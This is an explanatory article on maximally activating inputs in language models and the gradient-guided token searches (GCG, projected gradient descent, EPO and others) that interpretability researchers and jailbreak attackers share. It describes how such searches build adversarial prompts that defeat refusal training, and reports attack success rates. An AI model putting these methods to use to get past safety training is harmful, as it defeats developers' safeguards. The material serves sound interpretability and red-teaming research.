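# Maximally activating inputs and their use in jailbreaks and red teaming of language models

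## What is a maximally activating input?

A maximally activating input is a text that makes a chosen quantity inside a language model as high as possible. The quantity might be the output of a single artificial neuron or a signal spread over thousands of numbers, and the text might be a passage from a book or a string of word fragments that no person would write. Interpretability researchers, who study what the internal parts of neural networks do, collect these texts to work out what a neuron responds to. If every text that strongly activates a neuron contains a phrase like "for example", the neuron probably has something to do with examples. People who attack language models use nearly the same procedure to find a text that raises the probability of a reply the developers trained the model not to give.

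### From a sentence to a prediction

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, first splits an unfinished sentence such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. We assume here that each of the eight words is one token. Every token in the vocabulary has its own row of numbers, or vector, in a table called the embedding matrix. The model replaces each token with its vector and works with these eight vectors from then on.

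The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes one model with 32 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers at each token position. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They liken it to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it.

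Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions, so that something stored at "Dallas" can reach the position of "is". It works only backwards, which makes the last position the only one with access to the whole sentence. The second part, the feed-forward network, handles each position separately and contains the neurons. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set it out, a neuron's activation is

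n = g(x · w)

where x is the vector in the residual stream, w is the neuron's own list of input weights and g is a simple nonlinear function. The input weights work as a pattern detector. The larger n is, the more of a second vector, the neuron's output weights, the layer adds back to the stream.

After the last layer, one more matrix (the unembedding) converts the final vector at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. The next token comes from that distribution, and here it should be "Austin". To write a longer reply, the model repeats the whole computation with the new token attached. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces some of the intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic. It finds internal signals for "Dallas", then for "Texas", which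 combine with signals for "capital" to produce "Austin". A signal for Texas, which the sentence above never mentions, is the kind of thing one could look for inside the model.

### Neurons, directions and latents

Here, an internal unit is any quantity inside the model that a researcher can target, such as a neuron, and its activation is the value it takes on a given input. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, examined a neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an open research model. Its activation is 7.34 on the text "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example". Activations above about 5 occur almost only on phrases to do with examples, while many kinds of text produce lower activations.

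That mixture is common because networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so features overlap and don't line up neatly with individual neurons. A single feature may be spread over many neurons, even though networks have plenty of them. Elhage and colleagues put the usual number in one feed-forward layer at four times the width of the residual stream, which would come to about half a million in total for a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions.

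Researchers therefore also target directions. A direction is a vector v in the same space as the residual stream, and its activation is the dot product x · v, a measure of how far the stream points that way. Any vector will do as a target, which leaves the problem of finding directions that mean something. One popular answer is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder expands x into a much longer list of numbers,

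z = f(W x + b)

and its decoder rebuilds x from z as accurately as it can, while a penalty during training keeps most entries of z at zero. Each entry is an SAE latent. Because only a few are active at once, each tends to track one recognisable thing. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, worked with about 16,000 latents per layer in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One of them fires on text about the Marvel films, another on descriptions of magnets. Anthropic extracted millions of such features from the middle layer of Claude 3.0 Sonnet.

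### Selecting a text or constructing one

A maximally activating input for a unit is the text t that makes the unit's activation, a(t), largest. A unit has a value at every token position, so defining a(t) requires choosing one. Cardoso and colleagues use the last. The answer depends heavily on which texts are eligible.

One option is to search only existing text. The researcher runs the model over a large corpus, records the unit's activations and keeps the texts that score highest, which are called the unit's max-activating dataset examples. These examples are natural and varied, but they can mislead. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the example of an image unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch. A researcher can't tell from the picture alone whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. The corpus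 may also lack the most informative inputs.

The other option is to allow any sequence of tokens and construct the input by optimisation, which is called feature visualisation or dreaming. Trying every candidate is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives more than 10⁵⁶ possible twelve-token prompts. Practical methods start from some prompt, change it a little at a time and keep the changes that raise a(t). They often use the model's gradients (the rates at which the activation would change with each part of the input) to guess which changes are worth testing.

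A corpus scan takes a fixed amount of compute, and a single pass can serve thousands of units, whereas optimisation has to start again for each unit. In the experiments of Cardoso and colleagues, one optimisation run took roughly 80 seconds on a single graphics processor, so covering the 16,000 latents of one layer would take about fifteen days. A corpus scan therefore needs far less compute to survey a whole model, but optimisation needs much less for one unit, or for a newly defined combination of units that no earlier scan has covered.

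Constructed inputs have another problem, which is that they usually come out as gibberish. To quantify this, researchers ask how improbable a language model finds the text. For a text of n tokens the cross-entropy is, give or take the treatment of the first token,

H = −(1/n) Σ log p(next token | tokens so far)

and the perplexity is its exponential. Lower values mean more predictable text. Thompson and colleagues measured twelve-token slices of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and found a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 (a perplexity of about 40) with a standard deviation of 1.1. They treat anything below 6, roughly two standard deviations above the mean, as within the distribution of ordinary text. Inputs unlike the text on which the model trained are out-of-distribution.

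The cut-off is a convention. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks for methods that rewrite prompts, accepts cross-entropy values from 3 to 9. It has a lower limit because text with very low cross-entropy often just repeats the same word. Within sensible limits, the measure seems to work. On a subset of the paper's examples, human ratings of fluency rose as cross-entropy fell, with a correlation of 0.94 between the ratings and negative cross-entropy.

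### Origins in image models

The idea is older than today's language models and has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at a particular angle. Erhan, Bengio and others posed the equivalent problem for artificial networks in 2009 under the name activation maximisation. For images the simplest solution is gradient ascent, which Nguyen and colleagues write as

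new x = x + ε · ∂a/∂x

The network's weights stay frozen while the pixels move, in small steps of size ε, in whatever direction raises the activation a. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, then reported two findings side by side. When they picked out the images that most activated a unit, the images had something visible in common, but so did the images that most activated a random direction. And when they searched for the smallest change r to an image x that would make the network assign a wrong label l, by minimising

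c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

they always found one, too small to notice. Various photographs became "ostrich" after an average distortion of 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Many also fooled networks with different designs, or networks that had learned from different data, so the flaw wasn't peculiar to one training run. Random noise was a far weaker attack. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the images barely readable still left the network right about half the time.

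Two years later the method became famous as art. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, started from random noise and adjusted it towards an image that a Google classifier would label a banana. This worked poorly until they also required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as in real photographs. Their images of dumbbells included arms, perhaps because the training photographs always showed someone holding the dumbbell. They also amplified whatever a whole layer detected in an existing picture, which turned clouds into birds. A follow-up post, *DeepDream* (2015), used the name by which the method became known.

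*Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, explicitly connects these strands by arranging the methods according to how tightly each constrains the image. Unconstrained optimisation produces noisy patterns closely related to adversarial examples, while the tightest constraint allows only real images, which amounts to searching a dataset. The useful pictures come from intermediate constraints. In their experiments, random directions were also often interpretable, but less often than single neurons, which is a milder conclusion than Szegedy and colleagues reached. For text, a penalty on cross-entropy constrains the input in the way that correlated pixels did for the banana. Text can't be changed in the same small steps, however, because a token can't become slightly more like another token the way a pixel can become slightly brighter.

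### Refusals, jailbreaks and how evaluators score them

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue almost anything, including a request for dangerous instructions. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations and on ratings of its replies, so that it follows instructions and turns some of them down. The part of this work that concerns harm is safety training, and a reply that declines a request is a refusal. Refusing is a learned tendency that lives in the same weights as everything else. (A commercial service may add separate filters around the model.)

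A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Red teaming is the search for inputs that cause any kind of failure, so that developers can measure and fix those failures. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, described red teaming as the use of "adversarial methods to identify flaws and vulnerabilities", a definition that covers unforeseen behaviour as well as harmful output. Jailbreaking and red teaming may use the same tools.

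How much an attacker or tester can do depends on their access to the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, which includes its weights, activations and gradients. Outside users of a closed commercial model normally have black-box access, which means they see only its replies. Graham and colleagues found a trade-off between white-box and black-box methods. Asking a capable language model to rewrite a prompt, a black-box method, produces fluent text and can work when the trigger can be inferred from the context, but it doesn't reach the largest activations. White-box search can target those activations, but the text it produces is less fluent.

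An activation can be read off directly, but whether a jailbreak has worked is a matter of judgement. The usual statistic, the attack success rate (ASR), is the share of test requests on which a judge decides that the jailbreak worked. The crudest judge is a program that searches for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts a success when it finds none. This takes almost no compute, but it wrongly counts replies that agree and then turn into nonsense, as well as refusals that use other wording. It also misses replies that apologise and then comply.

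A trained classifier does better because it has learned from replies that people labelled as harmful or harmless. It may still misjudge replies unlike those in its training data, which is a real concern when the prompts are strange. A third approach is to give the request and the reply to a general-purpose language model with written grading instructions. This model can give partial credit for vague or useless answers, but its scores depend on which model is used and how the instructions are worded.

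These choices can change an ASR so much that the figure is nearly meaningless unless the judge and the number of tries are reported with it. Suppose an attack on 100 requests yields 60 replies with no refusal phrase, but 25 of the 60 contain nothing useful. Phrase matching gives an ASR of 60%, while a strict grader gives 35%. Similarly, an attack with a 5% chance of success per try succeeds on about 40% of requests if it gets ten independent tries at each.

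### One search, two places to aim

One experiment by Thompson and colleagues falls between interpretability research and an attack. They searched for prompts that would make Pythia-12B predict "dog" as the next token, and scored each prompt by the logit of "dog" minus the highest logit of any other token. They banned "dog" from the prompts because the search otherwise often just repeated it. One result, "animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your", scored 1.13, which means "dog" was the most likely next token. The highest score, 4.62, came from a prompt with a perplexity of nearly 19,000. They describe the task as an easier version of an attack that forces a model to output a particular sequence.

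Dreaming and white-box attacks both optimise a sequence of tokens against an objective that usually has a gradient, with or without a requirement that the text be fluent. The main difference, as Thompson and colleagues observe, is that dreaming targets something inside the model, while an attack targets the model's output. Cardoso and colleagues add that a jailbreak prompt can justify hours of computing because it works in many contexts, whereas dreaming must be quick enough to repeat for every unit. An attack can also succeed by several internal routes, such as suppressing refusal or diverting attention, but a search aimed at one latent specifies in advance which part of the model to activate.

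## How can text be optimised token by token?

Gradient ascent needs an input that can be changed in small steps, which pixels allow and tokens don't. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) therefore optimised the embeddings of a text, which are lists of continuous numbers, and then looked for the word nearest to each optimised vector. The vectors no longer resembled words. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest real word's embedding was 0.24, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Replacing each vector with its nearest word therefore gave a text that the optimiser had never evaluated, and these texts did worse than those found by simply searching a corpus.

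Researchers have found two better approaches. Relaxation methods let each position hold a blend of real tokens, adjust the proportions by gradient ascent, and round each blend to a single token at the end. Discrete methods use only real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to choose which replacements to test.

### Blending tokens and rounding them off

Looking up a token's embedding amounts to multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding matrix. The vector has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all the others, so the multiplication picks out that token's row of the matrix. A relaxation allows other numbers in the vector. If a position holds 0.6 of "dog" and 0.4 of "cat", the model receives a weighted average of the two embeddings, and the proportions can change smoothly.

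With no limits on the entries, gradient ascent makes some of them very large or negative. Passing them through a softmax keeps them positive and makes them sum to one, but the best blend may still be spread over many tokens, which is unlike anything the model met in training. Poerner and colleagues therefore used the Gumbel-Softmax, which *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) introduced as a smooth stand-in for drawing a random category. If p is the list of token probabilities at one position, the blend is

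y = softmax((log p + g) / τ)

where g contains a separate random number for each token, computed as −log(−log u) from a u drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Picking the largest entry of y is equivalent to drawing one token at random with probabilities p. The temperature τ sets how mixed the blend is. At high temperatures y approaches an even mixture of the whole vocabulary, and as τ falls towards 0 it becomes one-hot. The search starts warm and cools slowly (this is called annealing), so that it can explore blends before it has to commit. At the end it takes the top token at each position.

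Rounding a blend of tokens to a single token can undo what the optimisation gained. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, "salt" is (1, 0), "pepper" is (0, 1), and a unit's activation is four times the product of the two numbers. Gradient ascent would settle on an equal blend, (0.5, 0.5), which gives an activation of 1, but rounding to either token would reduce the activation to 0. Real networks contain many such nonlinearities, so a high activation on a blend does not guarantee a high activation on any of its tokens. Cooling makes the activation change less on rounding, because the blend is already nearly one-hot, but the remaining token may not be the best one.

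Poerner and colleagues tested relaxation methods on two small recurrent networks (an older design than the transformer) trained on 566,435 image captions, searching for five-word inputs that would activate 160 randomly chosen neurons. Gumbel-Softmax inputs beat the best corpus examples by a wide margin, while the simpler relaxations did not. For one food-related neuron, the best corpus phrase, "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", gave an activation of 48.4, and an optimised string about calzone, raspberries and pizzas gave 64.5. The corpus examples for another neuron were all about horse racing, but the optimised input mixed horses with motorcycles, which suggests that the neuron responds to a broader category than the corpus examples showed.

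### Why it failed on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, applied the same technique to BERT, a transformer that Google published in 2018. They started each run from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most, so the search only had to avoid lowering the activation. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570. Other runs ended with a lower activation than they started with. This still happened, though less often, when the search could change only one word.

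When only one word was being optimised, testing the whole vocabulary showed what the search had missed. In one case the best token was "hands", but the annealing had given it a very low weight early on and ended with a choice between three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron much. In another case the best token was "for", and the tokens with the most similar embeddings produced far lower activations, so gradient ascent had no slope to follow towards it.

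A discarded token is unlikely to come back. *GSQ* (2026), a paper about compressing language models, shows that the gradient through a low-temperature softmax shrinks exponentially as the gap between the top two scores grows relative to the temperature τ. For two tokens whose scores differ by 2, ignoring the random noise, the derivative of the blend with respect to a score is about 0.1 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1 it is about 0.00000002, so the search has effectively stopped.

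The code was probably sound, because when Bäuerle and Wexler used the same search to recover a sentence from the activations of a whole layer, it did comparably well, especially for early layers. A whole layer supplies far more information about each word than one neuron does. Individual BERT neurons may also be awkward targets, since *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) concluded that they don't correspond to clear-cut units such as words.

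### Projected gradient descent

Relaxation later recovered, at least for attacks, where the quantity to optimise is the probability of a chosen reply. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, dropped the Gumbel noise and controlled the blend directly. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every token weight, and move the weights a little way downhill.
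2. Replace the weights at each position with the nearest list that has no negative entries and sums to one. If a step leaves three tokens with weights 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, this projection subtracts 0.2 from each and cuts off at zero, which gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.
3. If the weights are too evenly spread, push them towards fewer tokens. (The measure of spread is the Gini index, one minus the sum of the squared weights.)
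4. Round to real tokens, run the model on the rounded prompt and keep that prompt if it is the best so far.

The subtraction in step 2 rules out most tokens. In one example run, it reduced the candidates for each position from about 65,000 to about ten. Step 4 matters just as much, because the search returns a real text whose loss it has measured, rather than a blend of tokens that someone still has to round to actual ones.

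Geisler and colleagues compared projected gradient descent with an older Gumbel-Softmax attack and with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the leading discrete search. After 60 seconds per prompt on Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, the attack success rate was 87% for projected gradient descent, 83% for GCG and 40% for the Gumbel-Softmax attack. They judged success by phrase matching, and the 40% is probably too high, since they also report that the Gumbel-Softmax attack barely gave the target reply a meaningful probability. Projected gradient descent completed about 28 iterations a second against 0.3 for GCG, partly because it ran 25 prompts in parallel. Removing its third step raised the remaining loss only from 0.078 to 0.085, so most of the improvement over Gumbel-Softmax came from the choice of relaxation.

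Several later methods address the same rounding error. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025) multiplies each weight by exp(−η × gradient), where η is the step size, and then rescales the weights, so those that start positive stay positive. A follow-up, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), adds a penalty on the distance between the blend and its rounded version. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) compares the loss before and after rounding and uses the difference to adjust how strongly it pushes the blend towards fewer tokens. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) returns to Gumbel-Softmax to speed up GCG.

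A harmless experiment in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) gives some idea of how much the restriction to real tokens limits optimisation. The aim was to find a 20-token suffix that would produce a chosen pattern of activations and so make a model reply in German. When the optimiser could use any vectors in place of tokens, 150 steps were enough to get German replies to 29 of 30 prompts on Gemma 2 2B and 28 of 30 on Qwen3 1.7B, well ahead of the discrete search. Unrestricted vectors are easier to optimise than blends, and nobody can type them into a chat window, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what one could expect from text. Doubling the target strength lowered the Qwen figure to 70%, because many replies were empty.

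### Using the gradient to make a shortlist

Discrete search avoids the rounding problem by working only with real text, but it still needs a way to choose which replacements to try. A twelve-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 600,000 possible single-token replacements, and testing each one would take a separate run of the model.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to estimate all of them at once. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient of the objective with respect to every entry of the one-hot vectors, including the entries that are currently zero. Call the gradient for token t at position i G(i, t). It equals the token's embedding multiplied (as a dot product) by the gradient at that position. The estimated effect of a replacement is then

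estimated change = G(i, new token) − G(i, old token)

This linear approximation assumes that the slope at the current text stays the same all the way to the new text, but changing a token is a large step.

HotFlip changed single characters to make a classifier fail. In one news item, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P moved the classifier from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. To combine several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues kept the ten most promising versions at each stage. They fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even when they required it to be at least 90% confident in its wrong answer. Changing whole words was harder, and under rules meant to preserve meaning and grammar, they found successful one- or two-word changes for only 2% of the film reviews they tried.

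HotFlip chose its changes by the gradient estimate alone. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the estimate only to shortlist k tokens for one position, then ran the model on each of the k resulting prompts and kept the best. This extra test helps because the gradient may not predict the real effect well, as *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) explains. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues wanted to find out what models had learned. They searched for a few extra words that would make a model fill a blank after a film review with a positive or negative word. A hand-written prompt gave RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, an accuracy of 85.2%, while the prompt from the search, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", gave 91.4%. BERT's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 82.3%, so the search worked on a model where relaxation had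 failed, though the target here was an output and not a single neuron.

Three years later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They developed it for jailbreaks, but the search step works for any differentiable target. GCG makes a shortlist of k tokens for every position, draws a random batch of replacements from all the shortlists together, computes the target's exact value for each replacement and keeps the best. AutoPrompt picks one position first and tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues found that GCG did far better than AutoPrompt with the same number of tests.

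### One GCG step by hand

Take a vocabulary of five tokens ("the", "banana", "for", "example" and "sample") and a prompt of two. The target is an imaginary neuron that fires on "for example". It reads three signals from the prompt: F, how much the first token resembles "for"; E, how much the second resembles "example"; and S, how much the second suggests a laboratory specimen. Its activation is

a = F + E + F × E − 2 × max(0, S − 1)

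The last term suppresses the neuron on specimen words, but only once S is above 1. The tokens supply these signals:

| Token | F (if first) | E (if second) | S (if second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| banana | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| for | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| example | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| sample | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The search starts from "the banana", where every signal is zero and so is the activation. Because S is below 1, the suppressing term is flat here and contributes nothing to the gradient. The gradient for each token is therefore just its F in the first position and its E in the second. With k = 2, the shortlists are "for" and "example" for the first position, and "sample" and "example" for the second. The batch is small enough to test all four:

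| New prompt | Estimated change | Activation when tested |
|---|---|---|
| the sample | +5 | −1 |
| the example | +4 | 4 |
| for banana | +1 | 1 |
| example banana | +0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient at "the banana" ranks "sample" as the best replacement, but "sample" is the worst when tested because it brings in the suppression that the gradient did not reflect. A search that relied only on the gradient would have moved to "the sample", whereas GCG moves to "the example". If AutoPrompt had happened to pick the first position, it would have ended this step at "for banana" with an activation of 1.

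The second step computes a new gradient. Because E is now 4, the product term raises the estimated value of "for" in the first position from +1 to +5. The test confirms the estimate, and "for example" reaches 9, the highest value for any two tokens in this vocabulary. The published version of GCG always moves to the best prompt in the batch, even when that prompt scores lower than the current one, so the activation can fall between steps.

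### Adding fluency

Nothing in GCG favours readable text. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for improbable text from the activation, but someone then has to decide how heavy the penalty should be, and the right answer differs from unit to unit. Thompson and colleagues designed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) to search with several weights at once. Its objective for a prompt t is

L(t) = a(t) − λ × H(t)

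where a is the activation, H is the cross-entropy per token and λ is the fluency weight.

Two of their prompts for the "for example" neuron in Pythia-12B show how λ changes which prompt scores higher. One is the fairly natural text quoted earlier, with an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48, and the other is close to gibberish, with an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. At λ = 0.1 the near-gibberish scores higher (9.34 against 6.99), and at λ = 1 the natural text does (3.86 against 2.00). Their scores are equal at about λ = 0.6. Neither prompt is better on both activation and fluency, so a researcher would want to see both. The Pareto frontier is the set of prompts that can't be improved on one of these measures without doing worse on the other, and EPO tries to find all of it in one run.

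It keeps a population of M prompts, each with its own λ. Thompson and colleagues used eight, with weights spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. In every iteration:

1. EPO computes the gradient of L for each member, including the fluency term, and shortlists the top k tokens at each position (k was 512).
2. It makes r copies of each member (r was 32) and replaces one randomly chosen token in each copy with a random choice from the shortlist for that position.
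3. It puts all the copies, 256 in this case, into one pool and measures their activation and cross-entropy.
4. For each of the eight weights, it selects the prompt in the pool with the highest L.

Step 4 selects with replacement, so one prompt can win for several weights and take several places in the next population. Requiring eight different winners worked substantially worse. Because every weight selects from the same pool, a copy descended from a very fluent member can also replace a member whose weight favours activation. The search tests 76,800 prompts over 300 iterations.

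GCG is the special case with M = 1 and λ = 0. The fluency term disappears, the pool contains only copies of a single prompt, and GCG selects the copy with the highest activation.

The model that measures fluency can differ from the model under study, provided they share a vocabulary. Thompson and colleagues found that a larger fluency model made the results easier for people to understand but required more computation.

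### Local optima

All these discrete methods change one token at a time, and sometimes no single change helps. If we add "such" and "as" to the toy vocabulary, the neuron might also fire on "such as", with an activation of 6. "For example" would give 9, but the search would first have to pass through "such example", which gives 4, or "for as", which gives 1. A search that reaches "such as" is therefore at a local optimum and will probably stay near it.

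EPO deals with this partly through restarts. Every 30 iterations it draws a fluency weight at random from the range 0.667 to 6, keeps the member that scores best under that weight and deletes the other seven. The frontier is much worse immediately afterwards because only one prompt is left, but within ten iterations it is typically better than before at every level of fluency. The results still depend heavily on the starting point. Across 60 runs on the "for example" neuron with different random starts, the highest activation found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single disappointing run is weak evidence that no better input exists.

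Graham and colleagues let other language models rewrite several tokens together. In their EPO-Assist variant, GPT-4o receives the current candidates every 50 iterations and proposes new prompts based on the patterns in them. The search then adds these prompts and refines them with further gradient-guided replacements. GPT-4o receives no description of the target unit, so it can infer what it does about the unit only from the candidates.

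EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of only continuing it. Every 15 iterations, the method freezes the quarter of the tokens that contribute most to the activation, freezes each remaining token with a probability of 25%, and has LLaDA replace the rest. In a 40-token passage, this replaces about 22 tokens at once. The method only works when the objective can be divided among individual tokens, as the average activation of an SAE latent can, so Graham and colleagues had to leave it out of a task in which the target was the model's next word.

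Graham and colleagues compared the variants on 205 SAE latents, counting only outputs within their accepted range of fluency. EPO-Inpainting reached a higher activation than standard EPO on 60% of the latents and a lower one on 37%. EPO-Assist did better than standard EPO on 57% and worse on 38%. The variants added negligible computing time, because EPO's own backward passes take up most of it. All three methods beat GCG on more than 90% of the latents, but the fluency filter accounts for much of that, since most of GCG's outputs fell outside the accepted range. The gains over standard EPO are moderate, and they report that the search still often gets stuck.

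## What do optimised inputs reveal that ordinary text does not?

Optimised inputs are most useful for finding triggers that are rare or missing in ordinary text, and they can correct a wrong guess about what a unit responds to. They are weaker evidence of what the unit does most of the time, because they show only what activates it most strongly.

### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues needed about 200 seconds on one graphics processor for each of their sixty EPO runs on the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B, or a little over three hours of computing in total. Some of the triggers they found, such as "for example" and "i.e.", would also turn up in a corpus scan. Others would be much harder to find that way. The table shows the relevant part of several twelve-token prompts:

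| Kind of trigger | Relevant part | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phrase | so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| Misspelling | Exsample | 5.04 | 3.89 |
| Misspelling | For exampl, | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| Spanish | ejemplo | 7.64 | 9.66 |
| Stacked phrases | ie example, if | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| Stacked phrases | for EX'd example | 8.85 | 7.25 |

Anyone could test a misspelling by typing it in, but only if they thought of it first. The stacked phrases are more interesting because they may show how the neuron works. Thompson and colleagues suggest that it responds to several phrases separately, so a prompt that contains two of them, such as "ie for example", activates it more. This is plausible, but the prompts in the table don't test it well because their other words differ too, and "ie example, if" scored lower than "so for example". A better test would keep the rest of the prompt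 fixed and add one phrase at a time.

They ran a similar test on a few other neurons, trying 32 replacement tokens at each position and recording how far the activation fell. This helps separate the tokens that trigger the neuron from the filler around them. A neuron in layer 2 depended on tokens near the end of its prompt, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier words.

At a cross-entropy of about 4, which is normal for real text, the optimised prompts activated the "example" neuron by 1 to 1.5 more than the corpus examples, which were the 64 strongest found in 500 million tokens of the Pile. The advantage doesn't come only from gibberish, but it does depend on pooling many runs. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, the best activation from a single run ranged from 0 to 8.6, so a researcher who did only one run might have found no fluent trigger.

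Finding inputs that activate a neuron more strongly doesn't always make the neuron easier to interpret. For a neuron in layer 3, the best corpus example produced an activation of 4.6. Optimised prompts produced higher activations, but even the strongest had no obvious theme. Some contained words for components, such as "nodal" and "subsystem", some contained numbered list items, and the word "depending" also had a strong effect.

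### When optimisation beats a corpus scan

Thompson and colleagues also tested EPO on targets with no expected meaning, using 50 random directions at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B. They standardised the residual stream x by its mean μ and standard deviation σ, and maximised its alignment with a random vector v:

alignment = ((x − μ) / σ) · v

One experiment compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile and with 1,024 prompts of random tokens. Some directions are easier to align with than others, so the experiment measured each result in standard deviations above the average for random prompts in the same direction. EPO reached the highest alignments when there was no limit on cross-entropy. When only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 were counted, the corpus scan did slightly better, although the two distributions were broadly similar.

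The scan had far more text to choose from than an EPO run, which tests only about 0.9 million tokens. However, one scan can serve all 350 directions, while running EPO once for each would process more than 300 million tokens, excluding the gradient computations. For random directions and ordinary-looking text, EPO had no clear advantage.

Graham and colleagues got a very different result for SAE latents in ContextBench. Their 205 latents, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, varied in how often they fire, how many different words activate them, and whether they fire on single tokens or across whole passages. As a black-box baseline, GPT-4o received each latent's published description and its top corpus examples, and tried to write something that would activate it more. The table shows how often each method's best text beat the best text from three of the alternatives, counting only text with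 a cross-entropy from 3 to 9:

| Method | Beats GCG | Beats GPT-4o | Beats corpus examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 92.4% | 97.3% | 95.1% |
| EPO-Assist | 93.7% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 92.4% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| GCG | – | 82.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | – | 17.3% |

An appendix gives almost identical figures for the 102 Gemma latents alone, so the table may not cover the Llama latents. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. On a scale where 1 is the highest activation recorded in the corpus, EPO's texts averaged 3.1 and EPO-Inpainting's averaged 3.8. But one corpus example scored 35, which shouldn't be possible if the records were complete.

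The different fluency limits may explain much of the disagreement with the random-direction test. A cross-entropy of 6 corresponds to a perplexity of about 400, and 9 to about 8,100, so ContextBench's limit of 9 allows much stranger text. The two tests used different models and lengths of text, though, so the limits aren't exactly comparable. The results also depend on how activation is measured. The table uses the highest activation at any token, but when Graham and colleagues optimised the average over the whole passage, EPO beat the corpus examples on only 67% of latents, and EPO-Inpainting on 50%.

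EPO loses its lead over GCG if fluency doesn't matter. Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations on 486 Gemma latents and found that GCG beat EPO on 63% of them. Their own method, ADAPT, beat GCG on 70%. ADAPT first grows prompts from single tokens and keeps the best, then alternates between gradient-guided replacements and replacements to which the model assigns high probability. They attribute EPO's weak result to its single population, which tends to fill up with minor variations of one prompt, whereas their version of GCG optimised six prompts independently.

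Optimisation can also target combinations of latents that may not activate together anywhere in a corpus. Cardoso and colleagues searched for a prompt that would activate the Marvel latent and the magnet latent at the same token, and found one containing "Stark magnet" (Tony Stark is a Marvel character). This doesn't work for every pair, because two latents that each need a particular token may be impossible to activate together.

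### Training a model to write the inputs

All these searches have to start again for each unit. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to write text that activates any given direction. This model is a copy of the open model Qwen3.6-27B, with the direction inserted into its residual stream at a placeholder token. It first learns from pairs of directions and matching texts. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for writing text that makes the original model's activations point in the requested direction, as measured by cosine similarity.

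When the target was an activation from an unseen passage, a single generated text reached an average similarity of 0.80, and the best of 64 reached 0.87. The best match in a corpus of 10 million tokens reached 0.60. A separate model assigned the generated texts slightly higher probability than the original passages, so the higher similarity didn't make them less fluent. On a related test, the model that generated the texts beat GCG and EPO, whose searches used 82 and 280 times as much compute per target as generating 64 texts.

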